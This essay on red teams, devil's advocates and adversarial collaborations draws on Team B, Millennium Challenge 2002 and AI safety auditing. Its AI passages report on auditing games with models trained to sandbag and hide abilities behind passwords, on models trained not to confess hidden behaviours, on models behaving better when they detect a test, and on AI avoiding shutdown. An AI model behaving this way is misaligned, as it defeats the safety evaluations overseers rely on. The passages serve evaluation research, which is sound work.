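Some critics accept that reasoning may have evolved for argument but say that people have since put it to other uses, such as making plans on their own. Mercier and Sperber allow for this because they claim only that argument is the main function of reasoning. The dispute matters little for accuracy, since a group benefits from having one-sided speakers and strict listeners whether those habits come from natural selection or schooling.

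A more important question is whether listeners are as fair as the theory requires. In the 1979 death-penalty experiment, people were strict but not even-handed, finding more fault with research that contradicted their views. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggested that their own puzzle gave a different result because the argument was so simple that people saw the point before they could think of objections. If so, we should expect fair listening mainly where a short proof exists, since arguments like those about the death penalty leave plenty of time to think of objections.

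The puzzles also gave nobody a reason to want a particular answer. A person who picks the 4 may be confident, but she loses nothing by changing to the 7. These experiments show that discussion can overcome confirmation bias, but they reveal much less about motivated reasoning. The competitive debaters described earlier had a side to defend, and debating did not remove their bias. Participants in the auction experiments also had conflicting interests, but they received feedback that debaters don't get.

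Another difficulty is that groups often fail to share what their members know. In experiments on "hidden profiles", researchers give every member the facts that favour a worse option, but divide the facts that favour the best option among the members. The group can find the best option only by putting these facts together. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that these groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact. Members spent much of the discussion on what everybody already knew. Defenders of the theory can reply that the members mostly began by agreeing on the worse option, so nobody had a reason to argue for the better one. But then the benefits the theory predicts depend on the group happening to contain someone who already favours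 the right answer or can work it out.

People may nevertheless use discussion too little where it works. In six studies with the Wason task, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*). A manager who makes this mistake might collect written answers to a technical problem and take a vote, which a correct minority would usually lose.

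When people hold strong opinions and can't prove who is right, a group may need someone who has not taken a side. Cardiff University's *how should we live our intellectual lives* argues that open-minded judges or moderators can often prevent highly biased debaters from polarising. A moderator could ask each councillor for an argument against the road, which would bring out the five that nobody had mentioned. But she can't bring out arguments that no member has thought of, and a council that agrees about the road has little reason to look for them unless somebody has the job of opposing it.

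## Devil's advocates and red teams

An organisation can assign someone to criticise a plan even when nobody disagrees with it. A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, an assessment or a system to find its faults. Armies use red teams to play the enemy in war games, and AI companies use them to look for dangerous behaviour in a model before its users find it.

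In a trial, two parties want opposite verdicts, neither chooses its opponent, and a third person decides. With a red team, one side wins by default. If a council asks an engineer to look for faults in its plan for a road, the road goes ahead unless she finds something serious, and the councillors who proposed it usually decide what counts as serious. They may also have chosen her, set her fee and decided which files she could read.

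But the council will own the road, and if it floods, the councillors will wish they had listened. So unlike a guilty defendant, they have a reason to want honest criticism. That reason is weaker if they have staked so much money or pride on the road that bad news now would hurt them more than a flood in ten years, or if the flood would mostly harm other people.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

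In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocates. He found that people who heard one made better judgments than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary. Valacich and Schwenk say in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that relied on an expert without any conflict. They say the same of groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic has to defend a rival plan built on different assumptions. In the laboratory, then, an assigned critic is better than none, but these comparisons do not show whether one is as good as somebody who really disagrees.

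The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks a sincere dissenter is much better than a devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a claim for injury compensation and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In one version of the experiment, the third person agreed too. In the other versions, he argued for high compensation, either because he believed it was right or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

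Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read. People who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, whereas sincere dissent led people to consider the case more widely. In a second study, Nemeth and her colleagues varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent again did better than devil's advocacy.

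In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. If a colleague believes that the road will flood, you can ask what would change her mind and may learn something from her answer, but a colleague who is playing a part has no such belief to change. Nemeth also argued that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

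The compensation case had no correct answer, so this experiment measured how people thought, not how accurate they were. Giving both kinds of dissenter the same script was the right way to isolate the effect of sincerity, but it left out the search for evidence, which is most of what a red team does. An engineer who spends a month looking for faults in the road may find an old flood map, which is equally good evidence even if she was only doing her job. By then she may also believe her own objections, since the debaters described earlier came to believe positions they had drawn by lot. Nemeth's results are therefore a stronger argument against asking a colleague to object for ten minutes at the end of a meeting than against hiring a red team. Ten minutes of assigned objections might even do harm if the group then thinks it has heard the other side.

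Real disagreement also takes less effort to get if it already exists. De Dreu and Weingart cite research by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which teams made better decisions when their members initially preferred different options. A manager could ask for everyone's opinion in writing before the meeting and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody disagrees.

### Team B

Critics who sincerely disagree pose a different problem, because whoever selects them can determine their conclusions in advance. The best-known example comes from the United States, where the intelligence agencies prepared an annual National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces for the president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed these estimates were too low, and in August 1975 its chairman proposed that outsiders analyse the same data. William Colby,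 then director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) examined the episode in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. Bush's office and the board set up three outside groups, and board members helped choose the people in them. According to Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, one group studied low-altitude Soviet air defence, another studied Soviet missile accuracy, and the third studied Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

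Pipes's group concluded that the Soviet Union intended to overtake the United States in nuclear arms and was building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. American policy rested on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nobody can win such a war because each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The group thought the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet generals shared this idea. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the group's report, still praises it for exposing this "mirror-imaging".

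The Senate committee approved of outside review but criticised how the board and Bush had carried it out. It said that the members of Pipes's group came from one end of the range of opinion, so that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined", and that the agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Moynihan replied that the group's task was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed sceptics about the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

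Moynihan's argument is a good reason to choose certain people to search for errors, but a poor reason to trust their overall conclusion. Imagine a panel of hard-liners that would report a Soviet drive for superiority 95% of the time if there was one, and 85% of the time if there wasn't. A reader who thought the chance of such a drive was 50% should raise it only to about 53% after the panel reports one. But if the same panel points out that the agencies overlooked a Soviet military textbook, the reader can get the textbook and check. Consistent with this, the committee found real give-and-take on the technical questions, but much less on the broad question of what the Soviet leaders wanted, which nobody could check.

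The committee declined to judge which side had been right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so a report that ignored accuracy could not be much of a guide to quality. His objection was fair. The committee's praise for the technical exchanges, for example, is no evidence that the exchanges produced correct figures.

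Wallop also listed the agencies' past mistakes. They had judged that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States. When it nearly had as many, they thought it unlikely to build substantially more, but it did. On this record, the advisory board was right to suspect that the estimates were biased in one direction.

Pipes's group was less accurate about the purpose of the build-up. Its claim that Moscow sought the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike added to later fears of a "window of vulnerability". In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, used Soviet documents to re-examine this claim and found that American estimates had overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. He also argued that even a theoretical ability to strike first would probably have gained Moscow nothing, because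 the outcome of an attack was so uncertain and the United States had so many other weapons to retaliate with.

The critics correctly identified a bias in the official estimates but then overcorrected for it. Defenders have tended to cite the group's influence rather than its accuracy. Pipes, writing ten years later in *Team B*, linked the episode to Washington's move away from mutual assured destruction, and Moynihan observed that the group's ideas had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year. But officials can accept a wrong estimate as easily as a right one. The exercise also had no judge to hear both sides and rule on particular points. The two sides met formally three times, someone leaked a garbled version to the press, and the argument continued in the newspapers.

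### Millennium Challenge 2002

A war game seems to avoid this problem, because a simulation determines who wins. In the summer of 2002, the United States military ran its largest and most expensive war game to that date. The game, which Congress had required, cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres by some of the 13,500 participants. It was meant to test new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare in an imaginary conflict set in 2007. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with most of the senior officers. A blue team of 350 played the Americans, and a red team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile power in the Persian Gulf. General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the game, had promised "free play" and said that the red team could win.

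The blue team opened with an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Van Riper struck first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives attacked. The attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what Van Riper remembered as five or ten minutes.

Kernan had the sunken ships put back into the exercise. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Department of Defense kept secret until 2024, Van Riper wrote that the controllers allowed only four sinkings to stand, none of them a major warship. He claimed that they had decided this by working backwards from the ships the blue team needed to continue. From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders about the red team's forces directly to Van Riper's chief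 of staff. Zenko reports that controllers told the red team to leave air defences in the open for the blue team to destroy and not to fire on troop aircraft. According to Van Riper, they also had it surrender two of four disputed islands because the blue team lacked the forces to take all four. When the blue team could not find the enemy commander Van Riper was playing, the controllers wrote his location into the script.

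Kernan gave his side at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours, and thousands of real troops were waiting for their part of the exercise. He also argued that the simulation had exaggerated the disaster. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes close to the coast, and the computer moved the simulated fleet there too. The navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences in the model because these kept firing at civilian traffic.

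Van Riper's report answers part of this. After the controllers discovered that some of the blue team's missiles could not shoot down weapons launched from the air, a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without hits from those weapons and found that this would have saved one cruiser. The recalculation didn't account for the fleet's position near the shore, which may have mattered more. But some of the model's errors favoured the blue team, which fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy would have owned even if the manufacturer had delivered them a year early.

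We therefore can't say how many ships a real fleet would have lost. But the attack did show that the plan had no good answer to a surprise strike at close range, and the blue commander, General B. B. Bell, said that everybody had learned a great lesson from it. Putting the ships back was also reasonable, since otherwise the troops would have gone home having tested nothing. The damage came from treating the rest of the game as a test. If controllers will adjust events until the blue team wins, it will win whether the new ideas are good or bad, so its victory is no evidence about them. Kernan's command eventually conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that "this scripting ensured a blue team operational victory". But at the time, senior officers told reporters that the game had validated every major concept and that nobody had rigged it. Kernan was more careful and said that only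 two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

Commentators quickly found a precedent in the Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) recalled that the umpires cancelled the sinking of ships that Japan then lost in the real battle. People remember this story because Japan lost, and they don't retell cases in which umpires cancelled sinkings and the ships survived the real battle.

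### What it means to find a fault, or to find none

AI companies ask red teams to look for ways a model might help a criminal, deceive its users or act against its instructions. An AI model is easier to test than an intelligence estimate because the red team can put the same question to it a thousand times.

A failure that others can reproduce proves that a fault exists, but not how often it will matter. As with Kernan's fleet, someone also has to check that the test setup didn't cause the failure. Finding no failure proves much less, because the result depends on how good the search was. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a certain dangerous fault, and the red team never raises a false alarm. The table shows how much a clean result should reassure us.

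| Chance that the search would find the fault | Chance of a fault after finding none |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

When a company announces that its red team worked for three months and found nothing, the public learns how long the search lasted but not which row of the table applies. If the first row applies, the result is worth almost nothing, however hard the team worked.

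Statistics can help estimate how often a model makes ordinary mistakes. If a tester asks a model 300 questions drawn at random from everyday use and it answers all of them properly, its failure rate is probably below 1%, because a model with that rate would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. But a model with a failure rate of 0.01% would pass the same test 97% of the time, and if it answered ten million questions a day, it would fail on about 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Malicious users choose unusual questions on purpose, and a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it.

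### Auditing games

One way to test how well a team finds faults is to hide some and see whether the team finds them. AI researchers call this an auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one that involved researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model is "sandbagging" when it hides its abilities. This matters because companies and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

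One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing worse on some tests than they were able to, and three were honest. To prove that a sandbagging model had the hidden ability, the team built in a password that restored it. The team could also give any model harmless quirks that would make it look suspicious. A second team of three or four then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. (Taylor and colleagues call the first team red and the second blue. This report calls the second team auditors, because they did the work it calls red-teaming.) A referee enforced the rules. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagging model and no more than 50% confident about each honest one, with evidence that the referee could follow.

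| Stage | Auditors' access | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | Could question the models and examine their internal workings | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second phase | Could also retrain the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors accused all three honest models and one of the two sandbagging models, and cleared the other. If they had declared every model honest, they would have got three right instead of one. Extra access in the second phase let them catch the sandbagging model they had missed, but retraining sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. If the auditors also stood by their correct accusation from the first phase, they must have accused all five. Accusing every model guarantees a perfect detection rate but does not distinguish sandbagging models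 from honest ones. Evaluating a red team therefore requires measuring both how often it finds real faults and how often it reports faults that don't exist.

Earlier blinded games, including one by Marks and colleagues (2025), did not let the opposing team build honest models to trap the auditors. Allowing this in the later game probably explains much of the poor score. In a practice game where the opposing team made only a token effort, the auditors' methods mostly worked, although they missed one sandbagging model.

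Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. They also trained their models directly to underperform, much as a dishonest developer might. A model that learned to underperform by accident could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent that audits them. The agent's success varied greatly with how researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to find than those learned from examples of the behaviour, and training models not to confess made auditing harder still. Tools that did well in separate tests often failed to help the agent. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of fault tested and to the combination of auditors and tools that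 achieved it. A high rate on planted faults may not carry over to kinds of fault that nobody has thought to plant.

### Who chooses, pays and silences the critics

A red team can also find a fault that the public never hears about. The company that makes an AI model usually decides who can examine it, and may have a say in what they publish.

One way to avoid this problem is for rivals to test each other. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published the results of running their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better, but that two general-purpose models showed some worrying behaviour, especially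 cooperating with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at respecting the order of priority among instructions, but less good at resisting attempts to bypass their built-in safeguards.

A competitor understands the technology, does not depend on the other company for fees and would gain from finding a fault. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, and the economic models discussed earlier suggest that fear of retaliation can discourage both exaggeration and honest disclosure. Both companies might also have preferred to reassure the public about AI in general. The published findings included criticisms of both companies, but outsiders can't tell whether either left anything out.

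In 2026, the companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms Anthropic announced in October. Six employees of the nonprofit METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

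METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can also publish without approval. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over publication because they worried about their trade secrets.

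The need for permission does less harm if everyone knows that the evaluation is happening. Anthropic has said publicly that SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August risk report. If no review appears, readers can draw the same conclusion as a judge who knows that a hospital report exists but is not shown it. Announcing every evaluation before it starts would reveal no trade secrets and would make it harder to withhold an unfavorable one without raising suspicion.

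Evaluators' financial ties and the way they are selected are harder to deal with. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a lab should evaluate it. Research on adversarial allegiance among expert witnesses supports their argument. A company that picks its own evaluators can also choose lenient ones, even if every evaluator is honest.

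METR's position avoids some of these problems, but it has a drawback that nobody has measured. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will learn things that no outsider could, but they may also come to like those people. Rotating the evaluators might help, and so might having a second group with no office at the company review their conclusions.

### Making the owner answer

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders at the command that ran the game and, according to Zenko, never heard back. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts that a journalist, Nate Jones, asked the Pentagon to release the report in 2013 and waited eleven years while five agencies reviewed it. The red team had found a serious weakness and explained it clearly, but nobody was required to respond to its findings.

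For a red team to prevent harm, it must have access to the part of the system where the fault is, find the fault there, be free to report it, and then get the owner to act. With invented figures of 90%, 60%, 90% and 50% for these steps, the chance that a given fault gets fixed is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 24%

Better tools that raised the chance of finding the fault from 60% to 80% would bring this to 32%. Raising the chance that the owner acts from 50% to 90% would bring it to 44%, and might only take a rule. The rule could require the owner to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date, either by fixing the fault or by explaining why it isn't one. Someone who did not work on the project would decide whether the explanation was good enough.

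The owner needs the right to disagree. Taylor's auditors accused three honest models, and a company that had to act on every accusation would have spent time repairing models that worked. Having the owner explain a disagreement in writing also gives the red team a claim to test. If Kernan had been required to reply, and had written that the fleet lost only because it was too close to the shore, Van Riper could have asked him to move it out to sea and run the attack again.

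## Scientific rivals who design a test together

Kernan and Van Riper did not agree before the war game on what a sunken fleet would prove, so each could explain the result afterwards in his own way. In many scientific disputes, too, one team publishes an experiment, a rival team criticises the method, and the first team replies, but neither has said what result would change its mind. In an adversarial collaboration, the rivals design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side.

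The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up a protocol for studies that scientific rivals design together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried it out, revised it and published the revised version in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already used a similar one in a dispute about goal setting.

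### What each step prevents

If the disagreement is deep, the rivals first choose an arbiter they both trust. They design an experiment together, and each says which results would at least partly change their mind and how they would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter records these statements, collects the data and keeps control of them. After the first results, each rival may propose one more experiment. Everyone then publishes a single paper, in which rivals who still disagree write separate discussions of limited length. If one rival withdraws, the arbiter can publish with the other. Many later collaborations also preregister the analysis by recording the planned statistical tests before looking at the data.

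| Step | What it makes harder | What a motivated researcher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| State predictions in advance | Claiming to have expected the result all along | Offer only predictions that matter little to the theory |
| Design the test jointly | Choosing a method that suits one side | Bargain for a test too vague to fail |
| Give the arbiter the data | Burying an unwelcome result | Refuse to take part |
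| Fix the analysis beforehand | Trying ten analyses and reporting the best | Argue that an eleventh would have been fairer |
| Publish jointly | Ignoring the result | Explain it away in a separate discussion |

The students in the 1979 death-penalty experiment found fault with a study's method after they had learned its result. A researcher who has already approved the method in writing can't do this so easily, but can still reinterpret the result, which can remove its value as evidence. Suppose a result has an 80% chance of occurring if theory A is true and a 20% chance if theory B is true. If it occurs, an onlooker should multiply the odds in favour of A by four. If B's supporters then persuade the onlooker that their theory, properly understood, also gave the result an 80% chance, this factor falls to one and the odds stay the same. If they had put the 20% prediction in writing before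 the test, the onlooker could reject this revision, at least until they supported it with a new test.

The choice of test matters just as much. If theory A gives the result a 55% chance and theory B gives it 45%, the result will favor A by a ratio of only 1.2, even if the rivals are honest. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from a collaboration between supporters of several theories of consciousness, warns that this can easily happen. Some theories predict the outcome of a given experiment only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Looking for a test about which every theory makes a prediction can also lead to a compromise that isn't closely related to any of them.

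### Linda the bank teller

Kahneman's dispute with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig was about a puzzle involving a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky thought that people judge these probabilities by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

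Hertwig thought that when researchers instead ask how many women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists", some people add the two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues to the party". On that reading, it is not a mistake to give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to remove the ambiguity and the error. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would remain.

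Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, ran three experiments. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of the groups in the table, and sometimes also how many belonged to unrelated groups such as high school teachers. A significantly higher average estimate for either combined group than for bank tellers shows the error.

| Experiment | Unrelated groups | "Bank tellers" | Combined with "and" | Combined with "and are" |
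|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 (Hertwig's proposal) | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 (Kahneman's proposal) | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's view. Hertwig then suggested dropping the unrelated group, and the error disappeared with his wording. The error returned when they added several unrelated groups, as Kahneman suggested. None of the three researchers had expected the unrelated groups to make this difference, and they probably would not have found it if either side had stopped after the experiment that supported its view.

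Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that under some conditions people do not judge by resemblance. They still interpreted the same table differently. Hertwig thought ambiguity explained the results of the second experiment well. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled it out, and that people think more analytically when given only one group to estimate. He admitted that he came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and he proposed an experiment that could refute it. If he was right, distracting people slightly should bring the error back.

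A later replication supported Kahneman's position on the wording. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested 1,032 people and found the error for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. But they found no error for James, a second character from the original study, and FORRT's database of replications records the outcome as mixed.

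### Income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that people's emotional well-being rises with income, but not beyond $75,000 a year (as summarised in *The Money Buffer Effect in China*). In 2021, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well past that point. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) tried to explain both findings in *Income and emotional well-being*, with Mellers again mediating between the two rivals.

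The earlier studies measured happiness differently. Kahneman and Deaton used a telephone survey with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt a lot of enjoyment. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 working adults on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. The collaborators suspected that happiness did stop rising with income, but only among an unhappy minority, and they tested this in Killingsworth's data. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among happier people it kept rising, and in the happiest group it rose faster at high incomes.

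An example with invented figures shows how both researchers could have missed this. Suppose that at an income of $100,000, 15 people in 100 rate their happiness at 40 and the other 85 rate it at 65. At $400,000, the 15 still rate it at 40, but the other 85 rate it at 72. If everyone with a rating above 50 answers yes when asked whether they are happy, 85% say yes at both incomes, and happiness seems to have stopped rising. On the continuous scale, the average rises from about 61 to 67, which hides the fact that 15 people in 100 gained nothing.

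The joint paper says that Kahneman and Deaton would have been right if they had described their result as being about unhappiness. Killingsworth had assumed that income affects everyone's happiness in much the same way. These are real concessions, but neither side had to give up what it had observed, which must have made agreement easier. The collaborators also tested their explanation only on data that one of them already had. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), a study of 33 European countries, gives that explanation some indirect support. It found that emotional well-being rises with national income, and suggested that earlier studies had found weaker links partly because of how they measured emotions. But it compared countries' incomes, so it doesn't show whether richer individuals stay unhappy.

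### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration in terms of design and recording compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters think this happens mainly at the back of the cerebral cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when information is broadcast across the brain, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process.

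Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Its authors included leading supporters of both theories. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, collected and analysed all the data. They recorded brain activity in 256 people by three methods, including electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

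Integrated information theory predicts that activity at the back of the brain will last as long as the picture is shown. Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears. The two sides also disagreed about which areas should hold information about the picture and which should synchronise.

| Prediction | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
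|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds the content | Back of the brain revealed both the kind of picture and its orientation | Prefrontal cortex revealed the kind of picture, but hardly its orientation |
| What happens while the picture lasts | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the picture did | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both predicted bursts |
| Which areas synchronise | No lasting synchrony at the back | None on the agreed measure, some on another measure tried later |

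A theory could often pass if a single feature of the pictures behaved as predicted, so a pass is less informative than a failure. The missing second burst is especially problematic for workspace theory, because the same prefrontal areas responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other areas responded when they vanished. The missing synchrony is weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because one analysis had only 12 electrodes in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

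The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Supporters of each theory added their own interpretation, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. The design allowed for many interpretations. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that it tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, so theorists can change the location and keep the mathematical or computational core. Critics can also object that participants saw every picture consciously, so the recordings may show how the brain processes pictures in general. Ferrante and colleagues had a good answer. If consciousness requires a certain mechanism, that mechanism should be active whenever someone is conscious, so its absence counts against the theory.

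The fiercest dispute involved researchers outside the agreement. In September 2023, after the consortium had publicly presented its first results, more than 100 of them signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central ideas. The theory's supporters had agreed to those predictions, but an agreement between two sides does not oblige anyone else to accept that the test was a good one.

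*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of tests, this time in monkeys and mice. Animal experiments could supply recordings from single neurons, which the human study lacked.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an attempt to apply the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100. Rivals in a laboratory dispute can both see the result, but nobody can settle this question for decades. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about this risk and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were specialists, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and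 by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Their median forecasts barely converged:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

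The worried group's forecast was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times as high at the end. Many participants did not attribute even this change to arguments they heard during the project.

The institute checked several explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was unlikely, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also gave similar odds that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society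 would respond. Their forecasts were much closer for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics wanted to see a demonstration before they believed the theory, while the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. Yet the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. It suggested that the rest came partly from broader views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group thought of the large animals that died out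 after humans arrived.

The two groups could have failed to converge without any motivated reasoning. Suppose both saw evidence that was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, a forecast of 0.1% would rise to about 1% and one of 25% to about 77%. The gap would triple even though everyone had responded correctly. The organisers had also recruited people because they disagreed strongly. Still, evidence does not seem to have been the only influence, because one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

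Researchers will be able to compare the groups' accuracy in 2030, when most of the project's short-term questions will have answers. So far, the collaboration has shown where the groups disagree, but it offers little help in deciding which group to believe.

### Changed minds or better evidence

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. When asked whether they or their rivals had changed their minds, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their rivals had not changed their views enough.

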